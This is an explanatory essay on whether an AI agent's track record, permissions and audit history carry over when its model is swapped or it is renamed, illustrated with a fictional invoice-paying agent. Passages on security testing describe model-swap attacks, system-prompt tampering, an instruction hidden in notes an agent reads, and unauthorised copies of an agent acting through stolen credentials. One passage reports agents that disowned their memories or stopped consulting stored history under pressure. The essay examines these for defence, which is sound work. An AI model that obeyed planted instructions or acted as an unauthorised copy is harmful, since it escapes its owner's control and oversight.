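# Which unit carries an AI agent's track record when its memory outlives its model

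## What an agent is made of, and what changes when it is upgraded or renamed

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or paying bills. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next. Some agents run for months and build up a track record, which is the evidence of past conduct that people use to predict or judge them. An agent's owner may let it do more as its record grows. The owner also changes the agent during that time, typically by swapping in a newer model and sometimes by renaming the agent, but keeps its stored notes. It is then unclear how much of the record still applies, because it is unclear which parts of the agent the record describes.

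### The parts of a deployed agent

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces the agent's output as text. By itself, it retains nothing between calls. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs the tools and carries out its actions. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, describes the basic loop. The model calls a tool, the result is added to the text so far, and the model continues from the longer text.

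*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) divides an agent into six components: the model, a memory store, a context constructor that assembles what the model sees at each turn, a layer that sends work to tools and subagents, the loop that keeps the process going, and a verification and governance layer that checks actions before they take effect. Gu chose this division because an engineer can change, switch off or measure each of the other five components while the model stays the same. If the governance layer is switched off, for example, the same model acts like a noticeably different agent. Gu therefore argues that many published "model scores" are scores for a model plus its harness.

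Most of what makes one agent an invoice clerk and another a programmer is text. The harness gives the model a system prompt that sets out the agent's role and limits, often along with standing rules and a memory file (stored text or data that the agent reads and writes across sessions). The role description, rules and memory file make up the agent's external state, which is everything the harness loads into the model from outside. A configuration is a specific combination of model version, system prompt, tools and settings, with or without the memory file. Thousands of copies of one configuration can run at the same time. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, similarly distinguishes the model, which it treats as stable until someone retrains it, from the agent, which it treats as a configured deployment that may last only for a session or a task.

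An agent also has an account, an owner and a display name. The account lets it into other systems. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that works in shared Slack channels and has its own account in each system it uses. It posts as the Claude app, opens code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a company's data under a service account that an administrator sets up. The owner is the person or organisation accountable for the agent. The display name is the label people see, whereas an identifier is a string that refers to only one agent.

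OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat apps, keeps many of these parts in separate files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for the operating rules, SOUL.md for the persona, MEMORY.md for long-term notes, and IDENTITY.md for the agent's name, "vibe" and emoji. Editing IDENTITY.md can be enough to rename the agent. Credentials, settings and session records are in a different directory, which users should leave out of the workspace backup. Someone who copies the workspace to a new machine therefore moves the agent's notes and name, but has to copy the session records separately.

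Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, observe that an agent's code package, bot account, host machine and model may each have a name, and that a new session may give any of these names when a user asks who it is.

### Which parts change and which stay

An agent's model can change very often. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, went through five configurations in three weeks while building an app with coding agents. The project started with Claude Opus 4.6, then used the same model with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), then a different vendor's cloud agents running GPT Codex 5.3 and later Composer 2, and finally Opus 4.7. Some swaps were experiments, while others happened because credits ran out or a model had begun to return half-finished work. The project's rules stayed in place throughout, including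 a ban on database triggers (code a database runs automatically when a row changes) that Meiklejohn had written after triggers spoiled the repair of a botched update. The models did not all treat these rules the same way, which is relevant to the later question of whether behaviour follows the memory or the model.

A swap can also happen automatically. Docker's configuration format for agents lets an owner list fallback models. In its example, the agent normally runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and switches to GPT-5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash when the first choice is unavailable. After a rate-limit error, it stays with the substitute for a minute before trying the original again. The agent's name and instructions stay the same. Two requests a minute apart can therefore reach models from different companies, and a user has no reason to notice unless a log records which model answered.

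Harnesses, host machines and chat apps are replaceable too. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent to a new host, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude (model and harness together), and from one chat app to another. Its installed identity, memory, code revision and past task IDs stayed intact. They claim mechanical continuity on this basis, but say the tests do not establish equivalent behaviour. The formal definition of a persistent agent that they build on the result belongs with the case for memory and lineage.

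Migration tools differ in what they transfer by default along with an agent's notes. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* describes a tool that moves an OpenClaw user's set-up into another harness, Hermes Agent. By default, it copies the persona, the memories and the list of commands the agent may run without asking. It therefore treats standing approvals as part of the user's data, but it moves secrets, such as a chat bot's access token, only on request. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes an import function that copies the text of notes from Codex, Claude Code or Hermes into OpenClaw but leaves out settings and credentials, so the user has to grant any approvals again.

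### Forms of agent memory

Two papers supplied much of the vocabulary. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrowed cognitive science's distinction between working memory for the task at hand and long-term memory of past events, facts and skills. In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the model itself calls functions to move text between its limited context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between main memory and disk.

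Current systems store long-term memory in three main ways, which Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *IFCMemoryBench*, compared on a single set of tasks:

- **Plain notes.** The agent keeps a text file, reads it for context and edits it as things change.
- **Stored passages found by search.** The system saves facts, summaries or fragments of conversation and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A query brings back the passages whose numbers lie closest to its own.
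- **Structured records.** The system keeps a database or a knowledge graph, in which entries have defined relations to one another.

Each form of memory has limits. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey by Pengfei Du (2026), notes that text in the context window is fully transparent but quickly runs out of room. Searchable passages scale to millions of entries but lose the links between them, so a query can find what is most similar but not what caused what. A structured store can return every failure involving one service in the past week, provided that someone designed the right fields beforehand. Many real systems combine these forms. OpenClaw, for example, writes plain notes, indexes them for search, and offers an optional wiki layer that links claims to evidence and tracks contradictions.

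Writing to any form of memory means choosing what to keep, so some information is lost. In their comparison, Du and colleagues scattered facts about construction projects across 4,016 earlier sessions, then asked 143 questions that required combining those facts with data from a live building model. The best system answered 32.4% correctly under realistic conditions. Often the memory contained something on the right topic, but the fact was stored incompletely or in pieces. Construction is a demanding field with its own data formats, so the figure does not transfer directly to an agent that manages a calendar, but it is still a reason not to treat a memory as a full account of the past.

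Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good place to see a notes file at work. Every session starts with an empty context window, and two kinds of file carry knowledge across. Users write one kind, CLAUDE.md, to hold instructions. The model writes the other for itself, and Anthropic documents the cycle in detail:

1. During a session the model comes across something that may be useful later, such as a user's request to install packages with one program and never with another. It saves this to a small topic file, and the harness stamps the file with the time.
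2. The model keeps an index of these files in MEMORY.md.
3. The harness measures the index. If it has grown past 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, the write still goes through, but the harness returns an error that tells the model to shorten the file.
4. When the next session begins, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, and drops the rest. The topic files stay on disk until the model opens one.

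The folder's location is normally based on the project's code repository, so a newer model working in the same repository on the same machine picks up its predecessor's notes. Both users and the model can edit or delete these notes at any time. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but not the notes, so a note can outlast the transcript of the session that produced it.

### Trust level, permission and audit history

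An agent's past leaves behind a trust level, permissions and an audit history, which ordinary talk of a "good record" groups together. A trust level is a forecast of how reliably the agent will act, based on its track record and on tests. It can be wrong, and it should change with new evidence. A permission lets the agent take a given kind of action. It can be wise or foolish but not true or false, and the person who granted it may withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a spending freeze. The audit history is the log of what was done, when, by which configuration and on whose authority. People can lose it, falsify it or file it under the wrong name, but nothing that happens to the agent afterwards changes what it should contain.

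An agent's permissions and its history also tend to be stored in different places. Teaching slides from UT Austin show the permissions in Claude Code as three lists in a settings file: actions the agent may take without asking, actions that need a human's approval, and actions it may not take at all. In the slides' example, the agent can read files freely but has to ask before it pushes code to a shared repository. In Claude Tag, an administrator grants access for a whole workspace and can adjust it for a single channel, while the system separately records every routine, every memory write and every network call that uses the agent's credentials. Anthropic advises administrators to start with a few channels, read that audit trail, and then extend access one grant at a time. Administrators use the history to judge how the agent is likely to behave, and that judgement justifies each new grant.

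A memory file may mention any of the three, but it can't replace them. The model may read in its memory file that small payments need no approval, but a payment goes through only if the payment system allows it. Anthropic describes the contents of Claude Code's memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and OpenClaw likewise directs users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits.

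A change of model may affect the log, the forecast and the permission differently. The log of last month's actions is as accurate as before. The forecast may now be wrong, because it was based partly on the behavior of a network that is no longer running. The permission stays in force unless someone acts. The rules in the UT Austin example specify a tool and a pattern of use, but not a model.

### Ledger and Quill

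In a fictional example, a company runs an agent called Ledger that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. Ledger has handled 1,000 invoices with 4 errors (0.4%), and it may pay up to $5,000 without approval. The company then replaces the model with a newer one, keeps the memory file and renames the agent Quill. The owner, harness and tools stay the same.

Suppose the memory file contains a note that one supplier sends every invoice twice. The new model can read the note and avoid paying double, although it has never dealt with that supplier. It is harder to say whether the company should expect about 4 errors in Quill's next 1,000 invoices, or whether Quill may pay a $4,800 bill tonight without anyone checking it. And if an auditor asks next year about an invoice that Ledger paid, will a search under "Quill" lead to the right entry, and will that entry show that the old model was running?

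The new name doesn't show what else changed. Suppliers would have seen no sign of a change if the company had replaced only the model and kept the name Ledger. If it had changed only the name, they would have seen what looked like a new agent, even though the same model was still doing the work with the same notes.

Practice has not settled the matter either. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists as an open problem whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another. The main candidates for what carries Ledger's record are these:

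- **The persistent memory and lineage:** the record follows the stored memory and the recorded chain of versions that links Quill to Ledger.
- **The exact configuration:** the record belongs to the combination of model version, system prompt, tools and settings that earned it.
- **The owner's account:** the record belongs to the account through which the agent acts, and to whoever answers for it.
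- **A registered identifier:** the record belongs to a unique string in a registry, which stays the same when the display name changes.
- **Nothing:** an agent has no part to which a reputation can attach.

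## The view that the record belongs to the persistent memory and lineage

A supplier who has written to Ledger every week for a year has dealt mostly with its external state. Ledger's notes cover the duplicate invoices, a ten-day payment term the two sides agreed on in March, and the company's rule that a change of bank account needs a phone call. The notes remain after the upgrade. The supplier never chose the model and probably couldn't name it. On this view, Quill is Ledger with a new name and one part replaced, so the record of 1,000 invoices is Quill's.

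There are practical reasons to agree. Some owners swap models as often as Meiklejohn did, and an agent that lost its record at every change would never build one. An owner could then also get rid of a bad record by switching models. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a long-lived agent of that name, argues that a persistent identity lets people delegate work based on an agent's track record instead of only its claims about itself. It also cites research in which users felt a real loss when a model update or a reset disrupted an agent they had used for a long time.

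Locke made a similar argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He held that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes, that it "matters not at all" whether the same substance does the thinking, and that reward and punishment should therefore follow the person. He called "person" a forensic term, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* connects with holding someone accountable for their actions. In the case for memory and lineage, the model takes the place of Locke's substance. But a notes file is not a consciousness, so Locke's account gives the argument its structure without being evidence for it.

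Memory alone can't link all of an agent's versions, so the view also needs lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the classic case of a lawyer who remembers paying a library fine as a student, but in old age remembers only her legal career and not the fine. If direct memory determined identity, the lawyer would be the same person as both the student and the old woman, but the student and the old woman would be different people. An agent has the same problem once it trims its notes. The usual repair is to count overlapping links, so the old woman is the student because she remembers being the lawyer, who remembered being the student. A recorded lineage provides these links for an agent because each version points to the one before it, even if the older notes are gone.

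### Zhao and Zhao's architecture

Zhao and Zhao have worked this view out in the most detail. They define the persistent agent as a triple, P = (I, M, B):

- I is the identity record, which holds the agent's designation, relationships and values.
- M is its private long-term memory, together with the state of any unfinished work.
- B is the "body", meaning the versioned code, prompts, tools, policies and tests.

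The parts that run the agent form a second triple, E = (R, H, D), where R is the reasoner (the model), H is the harness, and D is the host device with its services. Chat accounts, email addresses and other points of contact make up a separate set, S. Both E and S are replaceable. Moving an agent from Slack to Telegram changes S, and an agent with no chat account still exists.

In a pure migration, I and B must keep the same versions, but M may grow as long as an auditor can trace the new memory back to the old. Any other change to P needs its own authorisation. Zhao and Zhao call their account causal and administrative. Quill is the same agent as Ledger because of where its state came from and who approved the change, and similar behaviour is not part of the definition.

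They use these parts to separate several operations that people often group together as "resuming" or "forking" an agent. The last column applies each operation to Ledger.

| Operation | What changes | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | A new process starts in the same environment | Same agent | The server reboots overnight |
| Resume | A session or queued task reopens | Same agent, if the same state loads | Ledger returns to a half-checked invoice |
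| Migrate | The model, harness, host or point of contact | Same agent, once checks on the invariants pass | The company installs a newer model |
| Evolve | The body, through governed versions | Same lineage, new body version | The company adds a tax-checking tool |
| Update identity | The identity record, under set rules | Same lineage, new identity version | Ledger becomes Quill |
| Replicate | One saved state runs in two places at once | Shared lineage, with a single authority only if someone coordinates the copies | Two servers start from the same backup |
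| Descend or fork | A new agent starts under separate governance | New identity and new private state | The company builds a payroll agent from Ledger's code |

Ledger's upgrade is therefore both a migration and an identity update, and the company should authorise each. The new name becomes another entry in the same agent's history.

A valid migration has to satisfy six invariants:

1. **Identity and lineage.** The installed identity and its traceable ancestry survive, unless someone with the authority to do so approves an update.
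2. **Memory.** Memory and unfinished work continue from their recorded past, with no silent reset.
3. **Body.** The same version of the body runs afterwards, unless someone separately approves a new one.
4. **Authority.** Among the copies that cooperate with the scheme, at most one may continue the agent's work and act on the outside world in its name.
5. **Capability.** Any ability gained or lost in the new environment is visible, and nobody mistakes it for a change of identity.
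6. **Self-description.** Labels such as the name of the host or the chat bot do not overwrite the installed identity.

None of the six is about how well the agent does its job. Ledger's error rate could rise from 0.4% to 4% after the upgrade without breaking any of them.

### Ledger's upgrade, step by step

Suppose that on the afternoon of the upgrade, Ledger has twelve invoices waiting and has just sent a $3,200 payment, for which the bank's confirmation hasn't arrived. Under Zhao and Zhao's protocol, the company would follow six steps.

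1. **Quiesce and fence.** The company stops sending Ledger new invoices and lets it finish or cancel the one in hand. It then raises the authority epoch, a counter that marks which running copy may act. Any component that checks the counter will now refuse work from the old process.
2. **Checkpoint.** The migration software saves the versions of the identity, body and memory, the queue of twelve invoices, and the fact that one payment is unconfirmed. It can store a pointer to the bank credential and leave the credential itself where it is.
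3. **Validate.** Before touching the new set-up, the software checks the saved files against their hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes). It also checks the lineage and the file formats, and confirms that the new set-up can do what the work requires, such as calling the payment tool.
4. **Bind.** The company connects the new model and gives the new set-up access to the bank and to email.
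5. **Rehydrate.** The software installs the saved state and opens a fresh session, in which identity and body load as separate inputs. The new model does not take over the old session's conversation. It works from the stored identity, memory and task records, and it gets no work until the whole checkpoint is in place.
6. **Verify and resume.** The software runs health and continuity checks, and the new process takes the next epoch. It then has to settle the $3,200 payment. If the bank can report whether the money went out, the software asks. If the bank ignores a repeated request with the same reference, the software can safely send it again. If the bank offers neither, the software must stop, because a second attempt might pay the supplier twice. The twelve invoices then continue under their original task numbers.

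An auditor who searches for Quill next year can follow the lineage back to Ledger's invoices. The company still has to log which model was running at the time, because the model is not part of P and so would not appear in a chain of P's versions.

Zhao and Zhao write that a migration must preserve permissions or deliberately revise them. If the new environment lacks an ability the work needs, the work should stop, and if it offers a new one, someone should authorise its use. The protocol therefore rules out an accidental change to the $5,000 limit, but it doesn't help the company decide whether that figure is still sensible for the new model.

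### The migration tests

Zhao and Zhao built the architecture into an open-source agent body called Enoch and tested it in three ways. The first was a record of real use, in which a working agent moved from one host, Codex, to another, Claude Code, and to a new chat app. Hashes of the agent's identity and memory matched throughout, and all 22 past task numbers survived. Twelve replies after the switch to Claude carried the new model's label.

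The model and harness changed together in that move, so it can't show the effect of changing the model alone. The agent also had no unfinished task or pending payment at the time. Zhao and Zhao compiled the record themselves from private data, which they have published only in summary.

A second test covered unfinished work. An agent on a laptop put four records into a standard form, saved the result and paused. A desktop copy checked the saved file, resumed the same task and added up the totals correctly, while the laptop copy would not restart. Both machines used the same model.

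The third test was closer to an experiment. Zhao and Zhao fixed the inputs and the software in advance, then sent agents from Codex to Muse, an outside AI service whose model they could not identify, and back again. Each agent started with a new identity, three numbers to add and a multiplier. Codex computed the subtotal and paused. The copy on Muse recalled the agent's identity and a marker stored in its memory, multiplied the subtotal, wrote a second marker and finished the task. Back on Codex, a new copy had to recall both markers and the answer. After one qualifying run, five agents made the ordinary round trip. Five controls with the same names did the same sums but stayed on one machine with Codex.

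All ten runs succeeded at the first attempt. Each round trip passed 28 checks, including whether the identity file was identical byte for byte, whether the old memory had survived and whether the task had finished exactly once. The controls show that the task also works without a migration, but they show little about whether migrating worsens performance, because the sums were too easy for either group to do badly. Five successes are also weak evidence of reliability. If each migration had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would still succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Zhao and Zhao do not estimate a reliability rate, and a human operator relayed the exchanges with Muse throughout. The Muse runs also shared one long conversation, which may have helped Muse answer correctly about identity.

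In one further run, Zhao and Zhao killed the first worker process on the Muse side after it had received a request and before it replied. The saved task was unchanged, a second worker completed it once, and the software rejected a late reply carrying the first worker's one-time code. They did not test a crash during an outside action, such as the more serious case of a payment agent's process dying while money is leaving the account.

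Zhao and Zhao therefore claim only "mechanical continuity", meaning that the right files, task and authority arrived at the destination. They point out that an authorised successor may act differently, and that an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), an earlier paper on the same architecture, lists behavioural continuity after a change of model as unmeasured. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a separate benchmark of how faithfully agents express and act on an installed identity, but it compares separate installations and does not follow one agent through a migration.

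### Copies and single authority

Any answer based on memory alone has a serious problem, because text is easy to copy. Suppose a contractor leaves the company with a copy of Ledger's folder. The contractor's agent and Quill now have the same supplier notes, and both can point to 1,000 invoices with 4 errors. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) poses, as a question for future research, which is the original if someone makes two copies of an agent.

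Philosophers call this fission. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two different heads, and both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. If that kind of continuity were enough, both patients would be the original person, which is impossible because they are two people. A common response adds a "non-branching" condition, under which a later person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at that time. Strangely, you would then survive the loss of half your brain but not the successful transplant of both halves. If copying a brain's contents counted as continuity, someone could end your existence by making a copy. Under the same rule for agents, the contractor could erase Ledger's record by duplicating a folder.

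In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) prove a version of the problem for software. Suppose two candidates claim to be an agent's successor and present exactly the same stored state, but only one has approval from someone entitled to give it. A test that examines only the state receives the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to accept either candidate. It can't sometimes accept the rightful successor and always reject the other. To tell them apart, the test also needs evidence about who authorised the change, however detailed its examination of the state.

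He and Yu then generated artificial cases of valid and invalid successions. A check for text similarity between the two states accepted 60.0% of the invalid ones, and a check on lineage alone accepted 80.0%. Their full checker, which also looks at authority, sources and the agent's own rules, classified all 576 test cases correctly. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, so the perfect score shows that the checker follows its specification. The failures of the simpler checks are more useful here, because they suggest that "same memory" and "unbroken chain" are both poor grounds for handing over a record.

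Zhao and Zhao's answer is their fourth invariant, which allows only one copy to hold authority. They enforce it by fencing, a technique from distributed computing. Kleppmann (2016) discusses the fault that fencing guards against, in which two machines act as if they hold the same exclusive lock on a file. Hazelcast, which makes software for coordinating groups of machines, documents the standard solution. The first machine receives a numbered token with its lock, then stalls and loses the lock. A second machine takes over with a newer token. When the first machine resumes and tries to write, the service that stores the file rejects the request because its token is out of date.

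In Enoch, the authority epoch serves as the token. Within one installation, the software checks it before each protected action. When an agent moves to another machine, the export marks the old copy as fenced, and the new copy starts from a higher number. In the Muse study, no exported copy would run again. But the two machines don't share a lock, so if a move fails, an operator has to confirm that no new copy is active before reactivating the old one, and a careless operator could leave both running.

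He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, specify a stricter handover. Their "Continuity Kernel", a control layer that approves every change to an agent's official state, removes the old copy's right to write before it activates the new one. No copy may write in between, so a crash at that point leaves the agent idle instead of leaving two copies in charge. They searched 2.8 million states of a simplified model of the system and found no violation of its rules, though the model omits faults that occur in real storage systems.

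The kernel also keeps authority separate from memory when someone restores a backup. Suppose the company had cut Ledger's limit from $5,000 to $1,000 last week and then restored its notes from last month. Ledger would get the old notes back, but its limit would stay at $1,000. An agent also cannot propose a new state that contains the permission it needs to get that state approved.

Fencing works only where something checks the token. In the example code for etcd, a data store that many distributed systems use for coordination, the storage service itself has to validate each request. Slack and Telegram do not check Enoch's epochs, and Ledger's bank presumably wouldn't either. If the contractor also took a working bank credential, the copy could pay invoices regardless of the counter's value. Zhao and Zhao say their scheme does not cover such a copy. Stopping it would take a bank that checks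 tokens, an outside authority service, or someone who cancels the credential. The company would most likely cancel the credential, relying on its control of the account rather than on anything in the agent's memory.

Within its boundary, single authority is still a better rule than non-branching, because the company can name Quill as the successor even if the contractor's copy still exists. The audit history and any outstanding promises then pass to one clear successor. The rule is harder to apply to deliberate splits. In *Code Is the Body*, a descendant gets the parent's code but a new identity and an empty private memory, so it has little claim to the parent's record. Zhao and Zhao leave open what to do when several copies keep the memory and all have permission to run. Schemes for registering identifiers must also handle these branches and merges.

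### Letta's principle of continuity across models

Letta, a company that sells agents with long-term memory, goes further, arguing that two instances of one model can behave as entirely different agents when they have different contexts. It wants agents to carry their memories through many generations of models. In its *Context Constitution*, a document addressed to the agents, Letta tells them to prefer the identity they have formed through experience to that of the underlying model. One of the document's self-examination questions is whether the agent would be "the same AI" on a new model tomorrow. Letta has a commercial interest in the answer, since it advertises that users can easily move an agent's memories between models from any provider.

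The company turned the document into 17 principles, including "continuity across models", and tested whether agents would hold to them under pressure. In the scenario for that principle, a second AI plays an administrator who has just upgraded the agent from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. The administrator asks whether the agent feels like a new entity and would like to "start fresh", then spends up to 20 turns pushing it to say yes. A GPT 5.5 judge decides whether the agent gave in. Each model faced each principle six times, both with and without Letta's system prompt.

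Continuity across models was among the principles that agents broke most often. Letta's prompt helped considerably, but agents could still break the principle under prolonged pressure. One agent running on Opus 4.7 eventually denied that its memories came from its own past. Another attributed a past recommendation to "a prior process" and declined to accept it as its own.

The upgrade in this scenario is fictional. The agent receives a prepared memory and message history, and the judge scores what it says about itself. An agent could insist that it is the same Ledger and then pay the wrong supplier, or call itself brand new and still follow every old rule. Letta argues that the self-description matters because an agent that disowns its past may ignore its memory or its commitments. The transcripts offer some support for this, since GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed to stop consulting stored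 history after a user called it unreliable. That is a good reason to choose a model that uses its notes, but it doesn't show that an agent's record should follow its opinion of who it is. Letta also concedes in its constitution that some models have strong personalities, and that an agent may partly take on the identity of the model it runs on.

### Does continuity of state justify trust?

The obvious objection is that a trust level is a forecast, and nothing in the definition of continuity predicts behaviour. On the day the contractor copies the folder, the contractor's agent and the company's agent would check an invoice equally well if they ran the same model with the same tools. The forecast is therefore the same for both, although only one has the authority that makes it the rightful Ledger. Replacing the rightful Ledger's model would make the forecast less reliable without weakening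 the agent's claim to the name.

The best reply is that some of an agent's reliability is stored in its state. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, calls agents "Lamarckian machines", after the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. An agent can write down a mistake to avoid, and the next agent to start from the same files inherits the lesson. If Ledger made only 4 errors partly because its notes warned about duplicate invoices, Quill inherits one cause of that good record along with the notes. The company would then have reason to expect more of Quill than of the same new model with an empty memory.

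Nie and colleagues gave a fresh agent a bundle of experience from earlier runs of a benchmark of professional knowledge work, and compared it with an identical agent that had none. With the experience, the mean score rose from 20.64 to 48.44. The share of tasks with a negative score, where the agent did worse than if it had done nothing, fell from 21.28% to 3.78%. The fresh agent benefited from the experience even though it had taken no part in the earlier runs.

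That strongly supports part of the reply. But the experience came from the same benchmark, which probably made it unusually relevant, and the comparison did not involve a change of model. Another of their experiments suggests how much may depend on the model. An agent running on the model Nex 1.1 began at 60.8% on a set of 500 software repairs and reached 83.0% after twelve passes through the same set, saving its experience as it went. The stored experience was valuable, but the agent started with nearly three-quarters of its final score.

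Ledger's record probably has a similar mixture of causes, and the count of 4 errors doesn't separate them. Suppose the old model would have made 12 errors per 1,000 invoices without its notes. The notes then prevented 8, and Quill will avoid those 8 only if the new model reads and applies the notes as well as the old one did. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do that after a swap and how accurate the notes are. The notes also don't protect against mistakes the old model never made, since nobody had reason to write a warning about them.

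So continuity gives the company some reason to trust Quill, though less than the full record would suggest. It also gives the company an easy way to test Quill. The body in Zhao and Zhao's scheme includes tests, and in *Code Is the Body* a new descendant has to pass the tests it inherits before it can start work. The company could keep a few hundred of Ledger's old invoices, with the correct decisions, and run Quill on them before letting it pay anyone. Quill would then start with its own evidence of how well the new model works with the old notes.

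## The view that the record belongs to the exact configuration and lapses when it changes

If Quill has to pass a test on old invoices before it pays anyone, Ledger's record evidently does not fully carry over. A stricter view holds that none of it does. The count of 4 errors in 1,000 describes one configuration of model, prompt and tools. Quill is a different configuration, so its record is zero invoices.

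The case for this view is that a sample supports a forecast only about the process that produced it. When a factory replaces a machine, its managers stop quoting the old machine's defect rate, even if the operators keep their logbook. This doesn't assume that the new model is worse. Quill may make 1 error in its next 1,000 invoices, or 40, and the company can't tell which from Ledger's total.

Only the trust level lapses automatically. The company based the $5,000 limit on that forecast, so it should suspend the limit until Quill's own performance supports a new forecast.

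Software security already ties claims to exact versions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a vulnerability notice specifies the affected versions of a program and a firmware audit cites the hash of the exact file, so later readers can check whether the claim covers their copy. The paper calls a claim about an AI system "unbound" if the system's name no longer identifies the configuration that was evaluated. Such a claim may still be true of the old configuration. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

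### Evidence with an expiry date

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) turns the principle into a rule for how agents advertise their skills. Current protocols let an agent advertise that it has a skill but not how often it succeeds, so Mittal proposes that it publish a descriptor with that information. In his example, an agent that summarises legal clauses reports a reliability of about 0.91, gives the name, size and date of the benchmark behind that figure, and warns that accuracy falls on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens. The descriptor also names the backend version, v3.2, and expires after thirty days.

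If the provider changes the backend, the earlier evidence expires at once and the agent needs re-validation. A caller can give the agent a task with a known answer, or accept an attestation from an independent party that has tested it. Mittal wants the attester to publish a signed transcript of a public benchmark, so that a sceptic can rerun the test.

The version rule works only if someone notices the change, so the thirty-day limit caps how long people rely on old evidence if nobody does. Ledger's descriptor, which Quill couldn't reuse, might read "99.6% of 1,000 live invoices correct", followed by the dates, the model version and an expiry date.

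Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. Its simulation uses providers with invented reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.92 and doesn't query a language model. The paper therefore can't show how often a version change spoils a record, or why evidence should last thirty days rather than ten or a hundred. The rule also covers only changes to the backend, which Mittal defines as the model, possibly fine-tuned, so someone could rewrite Ledger's entire prompt without triggering it.

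### How to fingerprint a configuration

Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, covers more of the configuration. Anumati is a protocol through which one agent accepts another's terms of use. Kadaboina's worry is that the agent that accepted the terms may not be the one that acts on them. An agent running GPT-4o might record that it understood a ban on aggregating data, and its fine-tuned replacement might take "aggregation" to mean something else. Each consent record therefore carries a fingerprint of the configuration that gave the consent. The calling agent's software produces it as follows:

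1. It lists the model identifier, the tools and the reasoning settings. These settings include the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and any options for step-by-step reasoning or document retrieval.
2. It writes the list in a standard format with the entries in alphabetical order, so that identical settings always give identical text.
3. It leaves the field for the fingerprint itself blank, since a hash can't be computed from text that already contains it.
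4. It hashes the text with a standard function, SHA-256.
5. It stores the hash in the consent record. If the agent's current fingerprint later differs from the stored one, its calls to the other agent have to stop until it consents again.

The caller must renew its consent in three cases. If the other agent publishes new terms, the caller must read them and decide again. If the caller's fingerprint changes, the caller must reconsider every clause. If the person or organisation behind the caller changes, the whole process starts over. The agent that sets the terms can choose how strict to be, so a financial service might require renewal after any change, while a low-stakes service might require it only when its own terms change.

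Anumati treats past consent records differently from current consent. It files the records under an identifier tied to the organisation, and a new version of the agent inherits them. A supplier that used the protocol could look up everything Ledger had agreed to, but Quill would have to read the terms again.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use a similar comparison to block an agent from running. Their software specifies an approved model, an approved set of tools and a hash of the approved system prompt. If the agent differs in any of these, the software rejects the request before it reaches the model. In the version they released for use between organisations, the caller's organisation writes the approved values into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiver compares with the token.

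They tested the checks in a simulated network of eight organisations, though the attacks involved only two. They ran each attack on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions. The system stopped none of the attempts to secretly replace the model without the configuration check, and all of them with it. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its job, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The check also raised the share of system prompt tampering attempts that the system stopped from 27% to 100%.

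The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the software compared values that the simulated attacker could not falsify. Everything ran in one process on one machine, and the results don't come from the released package. In real use, the agent's host machine writes the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. Kadaboina's fingerprint has the same weakness, since the caller reports it and the other side can't verify it.

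Even an accurate report shows only that the agent is running what someone approved. Quill would fail the check until the company approved the new model, then pass immediately, even if no one had tested Quill on an invoice.

### Should the hash include the memory file?

Neither scheme includes the contents of the memory file. If the company added them, saving a note about a supplier's new address would change Ledger's hash, and its record would lapse before the next session. Ledger could never accumulate 1,000 invoices under one hash. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for robots in hospitals and warehouses. If learning changes the certified identity, every round of learning requires a new certificate, and the compliance paperwork can't be completed fast enough.

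Leaving the memory out has the opposite fault. Someone could delete Ledger's note about duplicate invoices, or add one saying that changes of bank account no longer need a phone call, and the fingerprint would stay the same. One of Nguyen and Husain's attacks was similar. They hid an instruction in notes that an agent had to read, and the system stopped the attack in 52% of trials both before and after they switched on the configuration check. Those notes were office records rather than the agent's own memory file, but a hash of the model, tools and prompt covers neither.

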